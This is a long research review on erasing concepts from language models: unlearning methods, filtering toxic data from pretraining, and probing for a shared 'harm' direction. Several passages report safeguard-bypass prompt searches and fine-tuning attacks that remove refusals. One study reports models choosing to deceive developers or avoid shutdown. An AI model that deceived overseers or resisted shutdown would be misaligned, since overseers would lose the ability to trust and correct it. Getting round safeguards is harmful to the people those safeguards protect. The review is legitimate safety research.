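Gandikota and colleagues want an edited model to show no trace of the erased knowledge (innocence), write fluently when someone raises the subject (seamlessness), and keep its other abilities (specificity). They measured fluency by how well a second model could predict the edited model's text, where a lower number means more predictable text. The table shows the results for Harry Potter on Llama 2 7B Chat.

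| Method | Harry Potter questions | MMLU | Fluency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 66.4% | 47.0% | 3.6 |
| RMU | 51.0% | 44.2% | 3.7 |
| WhoIsHarryPotter | 58.6% | 43.1% | 3.4 |
| ELM | 38.3% | 45.3% | 3.4 |

Guessing would score 25%, so ELM removed about two thirds of the model's lead over guessing. It did much better than WhoIsHarryPotter, an earlier method designed for these books. Gandikota and colleagues acknowledge that RMU might do better with other settings.

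ELM came closer to reducing accuracy on hazardous subjects to chance. Llama 3 70B's score on the biology questions in WMDP fell from 82.4% to 32.1%, while its MMLU score fell only from 77.7% to 75.7%. In the smaller Zephyr-7B, accuracy on harmless subjects close to the target also fell slightly.

To test whether the model's judgement mattered, they replaced ELM's target probabilities with random values. Zephyr-7B's biology score then fell only from 64.4% to 57.9%, compared with 29.7% for the full method. But its computer security score fell from 44.3% to 28.7%, close to ELM's 27.2%. The model's judgement therefore helped with biology, but almost any disruption seems to have been enough to lower the computer security score.

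The fluent output also shows that the edited model still recognises the subject. Ideally, it would behave as if the concept had been absent from its training data. But for smaller models, Gandikota and colleagues added training on responses that call the concept harmful and change the topic. When prompted about alphaviruses and vaccines, one edited model responded that the subject "sounds too dangerous to pursue", a judgement that a model with no training on viruses would have no basis for making.

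### Features that a person recognises

In Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, a person recognises the concept in the model's weights. The method, PISCES, applies a sparse autoencoder to the weight vectors that some of the model's layers combine to produce their output. It describes each vector $v$ approximately as a sum of features:

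$$v\approx\sum_f m_f\,w_f$$

Here $w_f$ is the direction of feature $f$, and $m_f$ is the amount of it in the vector. Multiplying $w_f$ by the model's output matrix gives every token in the vocabulary a score, indicating which tokens the feature promotes or suppresses. A feature becomes a candidate if enough of the highest- or lowest-scoring tokens relate to the concept.

For "Culture of Greece", the researchers started with "Greek", "Greece" and "Athens", and a program added similar tokens. They kept a feature whose top words were all forms of "Greek" or "Greece", some in German or French. They rejected another that mixed Greece with Italians, Egyptians and Tajikistan. This check usually takes less than a minute.

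Wherever a weight vector contains a lot of a chosen feature, PISCES replaces $m_f$ with a large value of the opposite sign and rebuilds the vector. This removes the concept and also pushes the model away from it. After the researchers erased Harry Potter from Gemma 2 2B, the model called Draco Malfoy's father Lionel instead of Lucius. When they erased golf and asked which area of a course contains the cup, it answered with the pocket of a pool table.

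Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested eleven concepts, including Harry Potter, guns, baseball and uranium. They also retrained the edited models on text about each concept, after filtering out sentences that seemed to answer the test questions. So any answers that came back had probably survived in the weights. The figures are percentages of the original model's score.

| Model and method | Target concept | Similar subjects | MMLU | Target after retraining |
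|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, PISCES | 14.3% | 84.1% | 97.2% | 51.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B, ELM | 15.0% | 53.9% | 89.3% | 85.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B, MEMIT | 16.1% | 38.0% | 56.9% | 52.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PISCES | 7.7% | 87.6% | 99.4% | 65.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ELM | 21.2% | 71.1% | 98.2% | 103.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RMU | 8.3% | 86.7% | 99.3% | 93.2% |

PISCES did less damage to similar subjects than ELM, but on Llama it was barely better than RMU before retraining. Its clearest advantage on Llama was resistance to relearning, though retraining still restored about two thirds of the original accuracy. On Gemma, MEMIT, which edits individual facts, was equally resistant to relearning but did far more damage.

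Retraining fully restored what ELM had erased from Llama, but in Gandikota and colleagues' own test, it raised Zephyr-7B's biology score only from 29.7% to 42.2%. They retrained on the original forget set, which should have made recovery easier. The two tests used different models and subjects, and perhaps different amounts of retraining, so it isn't clear how durable ELM's erasure is.

PISCES reduced Gemma's accuracy on Harry Potter to 4.5% of its original level, but only to 37% on uranium and 40% on pornography. Uranium has an exact definition as the element whose atoms have 92 protons. But the autoencoder had no feature specific to uranium, only features for nuclear matters in general, while it had five for Harry Potter. A recognisable feature in the network evidently mattered more than a definition.

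Choosing features that match the concept doesn't guarantee that it will be erased, though. Across the eleven concepts, less accuracy tended to remain when the features matched better (a correlation of −0.72), but this correlation depends heavily on uranium and pornography. Every feature chosen for Culture of Greece matched the concept, yet 27% of the accuracy remained, while only half of those chosen for Ancient Rome matched and 3% remained.

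### Asking a model for the examples

ELM needs a forget set, and nobody can list every text about biosecurity or Harry Potter. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write the set, given only the name of the subject. The model divides the subject into 10 parts and lists 20 points for each part at each of four levels, from elementary school to PhD. It then writes five short textbook chapters on each of the 800 points. The forget set is the 20,000 longest sentences from these chapters.

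For Harry Potter, these textbooks worked better than excerpts from the novels, perhaps because the test measures factual knowledge and textbooks state facts that novels leave implicit. For biosecurity, the experts' forget set gave a better balance between forgetting and keeping general ability in five of six comparisons.

Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Domains to Instances*, instead have the model that is to forget write its own forget set. They define the target using a function $\phi$ that assigns each text to a subject. If $\mathcal{D}$ is the training data and $q$ the subject, the texts to forget are

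$$\{x\in\mathcal{D}\mid\phi(x)=q\}$$

together with any other texts that carry the same information. The definition leaves open how $\phi$ decides, so recognition does all the work that a definition of Harry Potter would otherwise do.

The BiForget method prompts the model for characters and ideas from the subject, uses these to prompt for more text, and keeps what $\phi$ accepts. It stops generating text this way when new text adds little variety. It then uses prompts designed to get round safeguards, and a test for memorised text, to find material that ordinary prompts missed.

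With ELM on Llama 3 8B Instruct, this set lowered the biology score from 71.1% to 29.3%, compared with 32.2% for the experts' set, but it also reduced general knowledge more. On computer security, the experts' set worked better, lowering the score to 27.1%, compared with 33.9% for the model's set. The original model had scored only 47.2% there and may have known too little to write a good forget set, which suggests that a model's own judgement is least useful where its knowledge is patchy.

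Small differences between forget sets mean little because the scores depend heavily on the settings. Using ELM with the same model and the experts' biology set, Zhu and colleagues reported a score of 56.7%, while BiForget's developers obtained 32.2%. On Harry Potter, with one standard method, BiForget's set preserved more of the material meant to be kept than the novels did, but it still scored only 20.7, compared with 74.5 for a model retrained without the books.

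### Common facts last longer

Even with a good forget set, some facts are easier to remove than others. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, trained small language models on 10,000 invented biographies in which one group of people appeared ten times as often as the rest. They then trained the models to stop answering questions about where people worked. In the smallest model, accuracy on those questions fell below 20% for both common and rare people. But when that model had to complete a biography from its opening, it retained about 20 points more accuracy for common people than for rare ones. Larger models retained even more of the biographies.

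The same pattern appeared in OLMo-7B, a model whose training data are public, with facts such as capital cities and who wrote particular books. Some common facts seemed to disappear when the researchers asked for them in different words. But the model could still recognise the answers. When the researchers showed it a question with its answer and asked whether the answer was true, its performance stayed at 99% or above.

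Harry's best friends probably appear on far more web pages than a minor teacher at his school. Erasure may therefore remove the model's knowledge of the teacher first, so a test made up of obscure facts would make the erasure look more complete than it is.

By contrast, *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) treats atypical examples with high memorisation scores as harder to unlearn. The two views are compatible because they are based on different standards for unlearning. Untraining one typical example requires almost no change to the model, but removing a common fact altogether requires undoing what the model learned from thousands of texts.

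### Where recognition fails

Under ELM's formula, the recogniser's mistakes carry over to the erasure. If each possible next word is as probable under the expert label as under the novice label, the target is identical to the model's original prediction and training changes nothing. A passage of fan fiction in which every character has a new name could escape erasure, although a reader would recognise it as Harry Potter.

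The reweighting can also amplify false alarms. For hazardous subjects, Gandikota and colleagues set $\eta$ to 500 on Zephyr-7B. If the ratio of novice to expert probability is 1% higher for one word than for another, the target multiplies the first word's odds relative to the second by $1.01^{500}$, or about 145. They suspect the reweighting is sometimes too aggressive, since the edited models' text is not always coherent.

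These errors are most likely in atypical cases, where people also make more mistakes, because a text without the usual names gives the model fewer clues. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, found that unlearning can similarly fail to spread to indirect questions. They used RMU to remove 25 facts about the Challenger space shuttle disaster. Direct questions recovered only 4% of the facts, but adding questions that never named the shuttle, such as one about "the disaster of January 1986", raised this to 80%.

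Unlearning also affected harmless uses of the word "Challenger". When Peleg and colleagues asked which letter is the first to appear twice in it, five of six edited models gave a wrong or meaningless answer.

Better training examples corrected many of these errors. Peleg and colleagues added questions that gave the answer and asked for the event, along with questions the model should still answer, such as ones about other shuttles or unrelated uses of "Challenger". With these, an existing method, JensUn, left none of the 25 facts recoverable, even through indirect questions it had not trained on. Accuracy on what the model should keep fell only from 51.1% to 49.1%. RMU still failed, and each topic needed a new set of boundary cases.

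Some training methods may tolerate a poor recogniser better. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes one that concentrates the target knowledge in a removable part of the network. When the document labels missed some biology, this method removed more biology than either of two filters did for the same loss of general knowledge. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar method that puts knowledge of Harry Potter in a component that developers can switch off. Given the opening of the first book, the model continued with characters from the series when the component was on and with a city council meeting when it was off.

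## Toxic language: a disposition and not a body of facts

A model can hardly work out the plot of Harry Potter or the details of virology from text about other things, but anyone who knows a language well can insult someone in it without having read that insult first. Removing toxicity therefore means changing how a model tends to respond, and there may be few facts to withhold. Filtering toxic text out of the training data can even make the tendency harder to correct later.

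Toxicity also lacks the pairs that exist for gender. "She was a doctor" and "he was a doctor" differ only in gender, so subtracting one activation from the other isolates gender. Wang, Sudhakar and Ji (2021), in *Simple Text Detoxification by Identifying a Linear Toxic Subspace*, pointed out that offensive words are numerous, often depend on context and have no inoffensive counterparts. They used a classifier to blank out words, such as "idiot" in "You're a complete idiot", until a sentence no longer counted as toxic, then estimated toxic directions from the differences between the original and edited sentences. This works for insults that depend on particular words, but not for a politely worded sentence that demeans a whole group.

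### Training on 4chan

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of OLMo-1B, a small language model, on data from C4 and 4chan. C4 is a filtered collection of web text with little toxicity, while 4chan is an anonymous forum with a great deal of it. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the share of 4chan from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, training each version twice.

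Their hypothesis was that a network squeezes a rare concept into directions that other concepts already use. They define the entanglement of a concept as its largest overlap with any other concept:

$$\mathcal{E}_i=\max_{j\neq i}\lvert v_i\cdot v_j\rvert$$

Each $v$ is a unit vector in the direction of a concept. Three directions in a plane, spaced as evenly as possible, are 60 degrees apart, and each has an entanglement of 0.5. If two of them move to 20 degrees apart, leaving the third 80 degrees from both, the third's entanglement falls to 0.17 and that of the other two rises to 0.94. An engineer could then change the third with little effect on the others.

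In a toy network that had to represent 12 patterns in only four dimensions, patterns that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the rest. As Li and colleagues added examples of the rare patterns, the entanglement of those patterns fell towards the average of about 0.8.

In OLMo-1B, they trained linear probes to predict whether people had labelled a text as toxic, rather than measuring entanglement. The texts came from ToxiGen, a set of machine-generated statements about minority groups. They fitted one probe to each of the model's 384 attention heads, the units that draw information from earlier tokens. On average, the probes were only about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained on 25% 4chan data than in the model trained on none. But the 4chan model had more heads whose probes were unusually accurate, which matters because the main correction method uses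 only the best heads.

They also examined the 50 tokens closest to the toxic direction in each model and counted about 6 toxic ones in the model without 4chan data and 11 in the model with it. The second list includes "stupid" and "worst", but also "Jew" and "Jews", so the direction may partly track which group a text mentions, which is at most weak evidence that the text is toxic.

### Worse at first, easier to correct

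Li and colleagues then tried to make the models less toxic. The simplest method was to ask for respectful output in the prompt. Their main method, steering, shifts the activations of 30 heads away from the toxic direction while the model generates text. They also tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on good responses, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it to prefer the better of two responses.

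Perspective, an automatic toxicity detector, scored the output from 0 to 100. The prompts came from ToxiGen and from Real Toxicity Prompts (RTP), a set of sentence openings that tend to lead to toxic continuations. The last two columns give the model's error in predicting ordinary text, which rises if a correction damages the model.

| Correction | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RTP, no 4chan | RTP, 10% 4chan | Error, no 4chan | Error, 10% 4chan |
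|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

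Without correction, the model whose training data included 4chan was more toxic on both sets of prompts than the model trained without it, but after every correction it was less toxic.

The advantage from steering is smaller than it looks, because the same setting did more damage to the model trained with 4chan data. It is fairer to compare medium steering of the 4chan model with strong steering of the clean one, since these left similar errors (2.85 and 2.88). The 4chan model then scored far lower on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly higher on RTP (14.3 against 13.3). The extra damage also fits poorly with the idea that toxicity had become less entangled, unless the same setting moved the 4chan model's activations further. DPO provides better evidence of an advantage, since with it the 4chan model's RTP score was less than half the clean model's at almost the same error.

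With steering, toxicity was lowest at 10% 4chan data and rose beyond that, though it stayed below the clean model's. With DPO, the ToxiGen score rose from 26.9 at 15% to 29.3 at 20%. Li and colleagues don't explain the turning point and say developers would have to find it by experiment.

They also used an automatic search for prompts that make a model comply with harmful requests. Against strongly steered models, the search succeeded 46% of the time when the training data excluded 4chan and 38.5% when it included 4chan. With 200 prompts, this gap could be due to chance.

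### Other tendencies

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (*Safety Pretraining*, 2025) found a similar problem with harmful text in general. They trained models on web text, taught them to refuse harmful requests, and then fine-tuned them on harmless mathematics problems, which tends to weaken refusals. Models trained only on the safest text complied with harmful requests more often than models trained on everything (43.8% against 38.8%). The safest text may also have been less varied, which could explain part of the difference. Adding rewritten versions of the harmful text, examples of refusals and explanations of why things are harmful lowered the rate to 20.0%.

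So a model may be able to learn about harm from descriptions instead of instances. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, varied when in training the removal and rewriting began. Starting earlier made it easier for linear probes to separate safe from harmful text. But with ordinary text generation, the most robust models were often those where these interventions began 20% to 60% of the way through training, so a clearer representation doesn't guarantee better behaviour. Starting at the beginning worked better when the system steered its output towards safety, presumably because steering uses the representation.

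In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied a different tendency, in which a model told it is an AI assistant chooses actions such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. Each question offered one acceptable and one unacceptable action. The table gives the share of unacceptable choices before any later correction. The second set of questions covered scenarios for which the researchers had written no training documents.

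| Training data | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra stories of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped here, much as leaving out 4chan made the raw model less toxic, but good examples helped much more. After the same further training, the model with extra bad examples also made fewer unacceptable choices than the ordinary one. This resembles the 4chan result, but Tice and colleagues also found that some ways of adding bad examples led to a lasting increase in unacceptable choices.

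### Facts and propensities

These results seem to conflict with the success of filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, where models trained without hazardous biology still lacked that knowledge after a good deal of retraining. O'Brien and colleagues offer a possible explanation. Precise facts come from a small share of the training documents, so a developer can withhold them. Propensities, such as being toxic or trying to comply with harmful requests, don't require precise knowledge, so a model can acquire them from almost any text. On this view, it is best to leave hazardous facts out of the training data, but training on bad examples can help to control a propensity.

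O'Brien and colleagues present this as speculation. The studies they compare used different models, filters, attacks and measures. A biology test measures whether the model's answer is right, while a compliance test measures whether the model tries to help. A model trained without virology data might agree to design a virus and then write nonsense, so the filtering would look successful on the first test and unsuccessful on the second. Part of the contrast could therefore come from the tests.

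A direct test would train the same model on two copies of one text collection, one with a body of facts filtered out and the other with a way of talking filtered out. Researchers would then measure how much retraining brings each back. If the hypothesis is right, the facts should take far more retraining to restore. The hypothesis also predicts that filtering should work on insults in a coded slang that only one forum uses, because understanding them takes rare knowledge, but should work badly on a fact that thousands of ordinary pages imply.

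One experiment comes close to that last case. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) built an artificial world in which drugs lead to good or bad health outcomes and harm has an exact definition. Saying that a drug causes heart failure is allowed, because a patient may need to know its side effects. Naming a drug when asked for something that causes heart failure is harmful. They removed every statement that went from a bad outcome to a drug that causes it, trained small models on the rest and taught them to refuse harmful requests.

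The models could still work out the harmful answers from the permitted statements. They gave harmful answers 30.6% of the time when the researchers wrote the start of the response, and 43.2% of the time after harmless fine-tuning. Removing every mention of a bad outcome brought both rates close to zero but lowered accuracy on safe questions from 73.5% to 53.9%.

Filtering the listed instances failed even though these were facts and harm was clearly defined. The success of filtering may therefore depend mainly on whether a model can use what remains to reconstruct what was removed. Many facts about viruses are hard to reconstruct, whereas insults are easy. This would explain most of the same evidence without strictly dividing facts from propensities.

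Rathi and Radford suggest another reason why toxicity differs from medicine. Their filtered models could recognise medical text because it was unfamiliar, but the words in a toxic comment also appear in harmless text, so filtering doesn't make them unfamiliar. Even with medicine, the results depended on how much text the filter removed at a time. When it removed whole documents, a model that had learned to refuse medical questions refused ordinary requests almost as often.

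### Removing the examples and removing the behaviour

The OLMo model without 4chan is close to what Triantafillou and colleagues would count as perfect unlearning of toxicity, since it was trained from scratch on hardly any toxic examples. On the exemplar account, it should have almost no concept of toxicity. But before any correction, it scored 41.4 on ToxiGen, not far below the 49.5 of the model trained with 4chan. Some of the prompts were toxic, so the model could partly continue the text it was given, much as the biology models could use an abstract in the prompt. Even so, removing the examples didn't remove the behaviour, and it made the behaviour harder to correct.

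The prototype account fits the probe results better. A summary based on a few unusual members is a poor guide to a category, and adding members should improve the summary. But this doesn't explain why correction became less effective above 10%, since extra examples shouldn't make a summary worse. The tendency to produce toxic text may have become too strong for the correction to offset.

If toxic comments are linked only by family resemblance, the behaviour could survive because its ingredients, sarcasm, blame and generalisations about groups, also occur in harmless text, and a model can recombine them. On the classical account, a model could learn what toxicity is from a good explanation without seeing an example, which may be part of why the explanations in *Safety Pretraining* helped.

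A developer may therefore be safest with a model that represents toxicity clearly but doesn't act on it. This controls the concept, which is almost the opposite of erasing it, and the control can be undone. *Beyond Safe Data* also describes inserting a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" after every short stretch of training text, so that the model learns to check its own writing. Attackers fine-tuned a larger model trained this way, using harmful examples. It complied with 7.0% of harmful requests when two protections that only a company controlling the model could apply were in place, and with 79.5% without them.

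### Whose judgement of "toxic"

All of these methods need someone to decide which text is toxic, and people often disagree. Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026), in *ToxiREX*, had three people judge whether each of nearly 3,000 Reddit comments in six languages might be seen as toxic, polarising or otherwise negative towards a person or group. The annotators were shown the surrounding conversation. Agreement averaged 0.42, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, and ranged from 0.32 for German and Dutch to 0.60 for Turkish. In one thread, a user asks why Ukrainian refugees think it is acceptable to join a protest in a country that isn't theirs. The question contains no offensive word, but the annotators agreed that it had a toxic implication.

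Schouten and colleagues examined 47 English comments to find out why annotators interpreted them differently. Most of the differences came from mistakes, answers that could both be right, or readings that other annotators accepted as reasonable. But they chose comments that everyone had already agreed were toxic, so the study shows that people can defend different views of what a toxic comment implies, but not that disagreements about whether a comment is toxic are equally defensible.

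Disagreement also depends on who is judging. Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, collected judgements of posts about eight groups, including Muslims, women and Black people. Three members of the relevant group and three outsiders judged each post. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts. In these disagreements, outsiders were more often the ones who saw harm, except on posts about Asian people, where members more often did. Some of the disagreement is probably ordinary variation, because agreement was only moderate overall.

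Context changed the labels too. Suvarna and colleagues had a language model write a comment before and after each post. For posts about Muslims, women and Black people, the added comments tended to change the label from harmless to toxic. For posts about the other groups, they tended to change it from toxic to harmless. As with consent in pictures, a classifier that receives only the post lacks information needed to label it correctly.

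The posts came from ToxiGen, the dataset that supplied the labels for the toxicity probes in OLMo-1B. ToxiGen's original annotation didn't match judges to the groups in the posts. Since members' judgments differ systematically from outsiders', labels from members could produce a different toxic direction, just as systematic errors in gender labels would change a gender direction. Existing toxicity detectors agreed with group members only 63.6% of the time on average. A developer who relies on outsiders' labels could therefore suppress slurs that a group has reclaimed while leaving remarks that its members find insulting.

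## Harmfulness itself

Guns, non-consensual pictures, dangerous virology and insults have little in common except that people call them harmful. A developer who wants to remove all of them at once might therefore try to erase the concept of harmfulness itself. Unlike "weapon", this concept has several serious candidate definitions, because philosophers have spent decades asking what it is for an event to harm someone.

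### Tear gas and golf clubs

The best-known candidate is the counterfactual comparative account, which holds that an event harms a person if and only if she would have been better off without it. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, states it in terms of possible worlds. Take the closest world in which the event doesn't happen, meaning the one most similar to ours, and compare how well the person fares there with how well she actually fares. If $W$ is her well-being, the event $e$ harms her if and only if

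$$W_{\text{actual}}<W_{\text{without }e}$$

This is a classical definition with a single condition. It explains why killing someone painlessly harms her, since she loses the life she would have had.

Johansson and Risberg give a counterexample in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*. The Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes. He could have left Batman alone, but if he hadn't sprayed one eye, he would have sprayed both. Batman is therefore better off than he would otherwise have been, so the account implies that the Joker didn't harm him, though most people would say that he did.

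Language models raise the same problem. Suppose a model gives a poisoner instructions that he would otherwise have found through a web search. The victim would have been no better off without the model's answer, so on this account the answer didn't harm her.

The main rival, the causal account, holds that an event harms someone if it causes her to be in a bad state. A stinging eye is a bad state, so this account counts the tear gas as harmful. But being dead is arguably not a bad state in itself, in which case the account implies that painless killing is harmless. *Harm* (Rabenberg, 2015) adds the case of a billionaire who is slightly harmed by losing a thousand dollars but is never badly off. A defender could reply that a bad state is one that is worse than before. But that definition implies that a mother who drugs her recovering son, so that he stays exactly as ill as he was, has not harmed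 him.

Ben Bradley concluded in *Doing Away with Harm* (2012) that moral philosophers should stop using the concept of harm. Rabenberg lists Bradley's seven requirements for an account of harm. It should fit the clear cases, apply to different sorts of beings, not assume that harming is wrong, and not depend on a particular theory of well-being. It should make harm worth caring about and a suitable subject for moral restrictions. It should also identify a "common core" that all harms share, so an accurate list of harms would not be enough. Bradley found serious problems with every existing account, called the notion a "Frankensteinian jumble", and thought it should "go the way of phlogiston", a substance chemists once believed burning things released.

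In one of Bradley's cases against the counterfactual account, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades him to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him. Bradley thinks Batman merely failed to benefit him. Hanna accepts the implication, at least if Batman would otherwise have handed over the clubs. Hanna argues that the Joker harmed Robin a little, and did so only by changing Batman's mind, so the change of mind must have harmed Robin too. Hanna suspects that people resist this conclusion because they are more willing to call an act harmful when they think it is wrong.

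That tendency could also affect judgements about the tear gas, since the Joker acts wrongly there. But suppose a pipe bursts and stings one of Batman's eyes, and the burst also prevents a second pipe from stinging both. No one acts wrongly, yet the first pipe still seems to harm him.

Johansson and Risberg reply to Bradley with a simpler account, on which an event harms someone if and only if it adversely affects her well-being. The gas adversely affects Batman whatever the Joker would have done otherwise. The many ways to affect someone adversely don't make "harm" a jumble, just as the many ways to murder someone don't make "murder" one.

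This is a good answer to the charge that harms have no common core, but it is little help to an engineer. Johansson and Risberg accept that their account is less informative than its rivals. They also suspect that different facts make an effect adverse in different cases, sometimes what an event causes and sometimes what would have happened without it. In *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, Unruh defines a harm as either a loss of well-being or the presence of ill-being. This definition has the same either-or form as the one Longworth and Scarantino proposed for art, but with fewer alternatives.

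Even a perfect definition of this kind would not sort texts into harmful and harmless, because the philosophers are defining harm to a person by an event, and a classifier receives only words. Whether a page about mixing chemicals adversely affects anyone depends on what its readers do, which the page doesn't show, just as a picture doesn't show consent. In practice, developers use lists of categories. Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies other models' responses as safe or unsafe, uses eleven, including violent crimes, privacy, intellectual property and specialised advice. People can use such a list even though it lacks the common core that Bradley requires.

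### Fifty-five kinds of harm

A network might have learned what harmful things have in common, even if nobody has managed to state it. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) looked for such a common core in Llama 3.1 8B. They took 55 kinds of harmful request, including racial hate, employment scams and weapons, with ten prompts for each. For every kind and every layer, they trained a linear probe to distinguish those ten prompts from ten harmless ones. The probes were right about 90% of the time on held-out data, and their accuracy varied little between kinds of harm.

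To find out how far the probes' 55 directions coincide, Shah and colleagues calculated their singular values, $\sigma_1$ to $\sigma_{55}$. The square of each one is the amount of the probes' combined squared length that lies along one of a series of directions at right angles, starting with the direction that accounts for most. The effective rank is the number of directions needed to reach 95% of the total:

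$$K=\min\left\{m:\frac{\sigma_1^2+\dots+\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_1^2+\dots+\sigma_{55}^2}\ge 0.95\right\}$$

$K$ would be 1 if all the probes pointed the same way, and 53 if they had equal lengths and were all at right angles to each other. Shah and colleagues found that $K$ was 1 in every layer except the second-to-last. Scams, slurs and bombs therefore appear to share one property inside the network, which would be something like a defining attribute of harm.

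Removing that property did not have the large effect one would then expect. After Shah and colleagues deleted each probe's direction from the activations, new probes were still right about 87% of the time. The new probes also largely shared one direction, which accounted for at least 84% of their combined squared length in every layer. Shah and colleagues suggest that each kind of harm may therefore have a nonlinear representation. But the new probes were linear too, so their success shows only that deleting the old probes' directions was a poor way to erase harm. As with gender, deleting the direction that one classifier uses can leave a linear difference that the next can use. LEACE would have removed that difference.

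Shah and colleagues also removed all 55 directions together at five layers, and removed only the main one in a separate test. Llama Guard then classified the responses to 100 harmful prompts.

| Removed | Llama: safe responses | Llama: general knowledge | Qwen 2 7B: safe responses | Qwen 2 7B: general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89% | 55% | 92% | 61% |
| All 55 directions | 91% | 51% | 94% | 63% |
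| Main direction | 91% | 60% | 92% | 62% |

The change from 89% to 91% amounts to two responses. Llama's general knowledge score rose five points after one removal and fell four after the other, so small differences here probably mean little.

It is also unclear how successful erasure should affect the number of safe responses. A model with no concept of harm might produce less harmful material, but it would be unable to tell which requests to decline, and these two effects could cancel out.

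Steering the activations away from the harmful end of the main direction worked much better than deleting that direction. At the best setting, all of Llama's responses were safe, with a minor loss of general knowledge. An automatic search for prompts that bypass safeguards succeeded 94% of the time against the original Llama and 50% against the steered one. Against Qwen, it succeeded every time, with or without steering. The direction therefore has some influence on how Llama responds to harmful requests, but that doesn't show that it represents what all harms share.

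### The same ten harmless prompts

All 55 probes used the same ten harmless prompts from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. Anything unusual about those ten would affect every probe in the same way.

A simplified case shows how much this could matter. Treat each probe's direction as the average activation for one kind of harm, $h_k$, minus the average for the harmless prompts, $s$. Suppose that the 55 kinds of harm have nothing in common, so that their averages all have length 1 and lie at right angles to one another and to $s$. If $s$ has length $a$, the share of the combined squared length along the main direction is

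$$\frac{1+55a^2}{55\,(1+a^2)}$$

With $a=1$ this is 51%, even though the harms are unrelated. Without the shared prompts ($a=0$) it would be less than 2%. To reach 95%, $a$ would have to be about 4.3, so the reused prompts explain the whole result only if they differ from the harmful ones in some large and consistent way, which they may well do. The harmful prompts also come from a single collection and are likely to share a style, typical length and way of asking questions that Alpaca's prompts lack.

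Other results suggest that the probes learned a good deal besides harm. Shah and colleagues combined them into one detector and tested it on harmful requests from another benchmark and on school mathematics problems. Its average accuracy was 65%, compared with 50% for guessing, although some middle layers did better. They also ranked the words in 300 sentence openings by the probes' harmfulness scores. The top ten for weapons included "Halifax", "Fairfield", "spokesman" and "the", and nine of the ten also appeared in the top ten for data theft. In another test, the word "weapon" scored 0.92 out of 1 in a sentence about a chef sharpening "kitchen knives and other cooking weapons".

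If the directions reflected kinds of harm, those for related harms should be more alike than those for unrelated harms. Shah and colleagues clustered the directions and compared the clusters with the broader categories in the dataset. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the average score was 0.0003 and the highest in any layer was 0.072. Each kind of harm had only ten prompts, so the differences between probes may be mostly noise.

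A simple control would be to train 55 more probes on harmless subjects, such as gardening and chess, against the same ten Alpaca prompts. If one direction again accounted for 95%, the original result would be no evidence that harms share anything.

### Ten languages

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, used many more prompts, about 200 harmful and 200 harmless in each of ten widely used languages. For each language, they subtracted the average harmless activation from the average harmful one. They trained classifiers that used one to ten directions derived from these differences, and tested them on six languages with little text online, including Swahili and Amharic. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that the classifier flags.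 A perfect score is 1.

| Directions used | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.866 | 0.781 | 0.680 | 0.776 |
| 3 | 0.879 | 0.768 | 0.690 | 0.779 |
| 5 | 0.879 | 0.807 | 0.713 | 0.800 |
| 10 | 0.895 | 0.815 | 0.720 | 0.810 |

Using one direction achieves most of the effect, and using ten achieves slightly more. The ten directions come from ten languages, not ten kinds of harm, and the prompts in each language are translations of the same English ones. The extra directions may only help with differences between languages, so the improvement doesn't show that harm has several dimensions.

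Aziz and colleagues also took their harmless prompts from Alpaca. They tested the classifiers on two further collections of harmful prompts, one of which native speakers had written or edited to cover risks specific to Indonesia. The best classifiers for Gemma were right 93% and 90% of the time, giving harmful and harmless prompts equal weight, so the direction is not tied to one collection of harmful prompts. But the harmless prompts in these tests were still Alpaca's or translations of them, so a detector of anything unlike Alpaca might also have scored well. Adding more of the direction to the activations made the models decline more harmful requests, which is better evidence that the direction concerns harm, because one that only marked style would be unlikely to have that effect.

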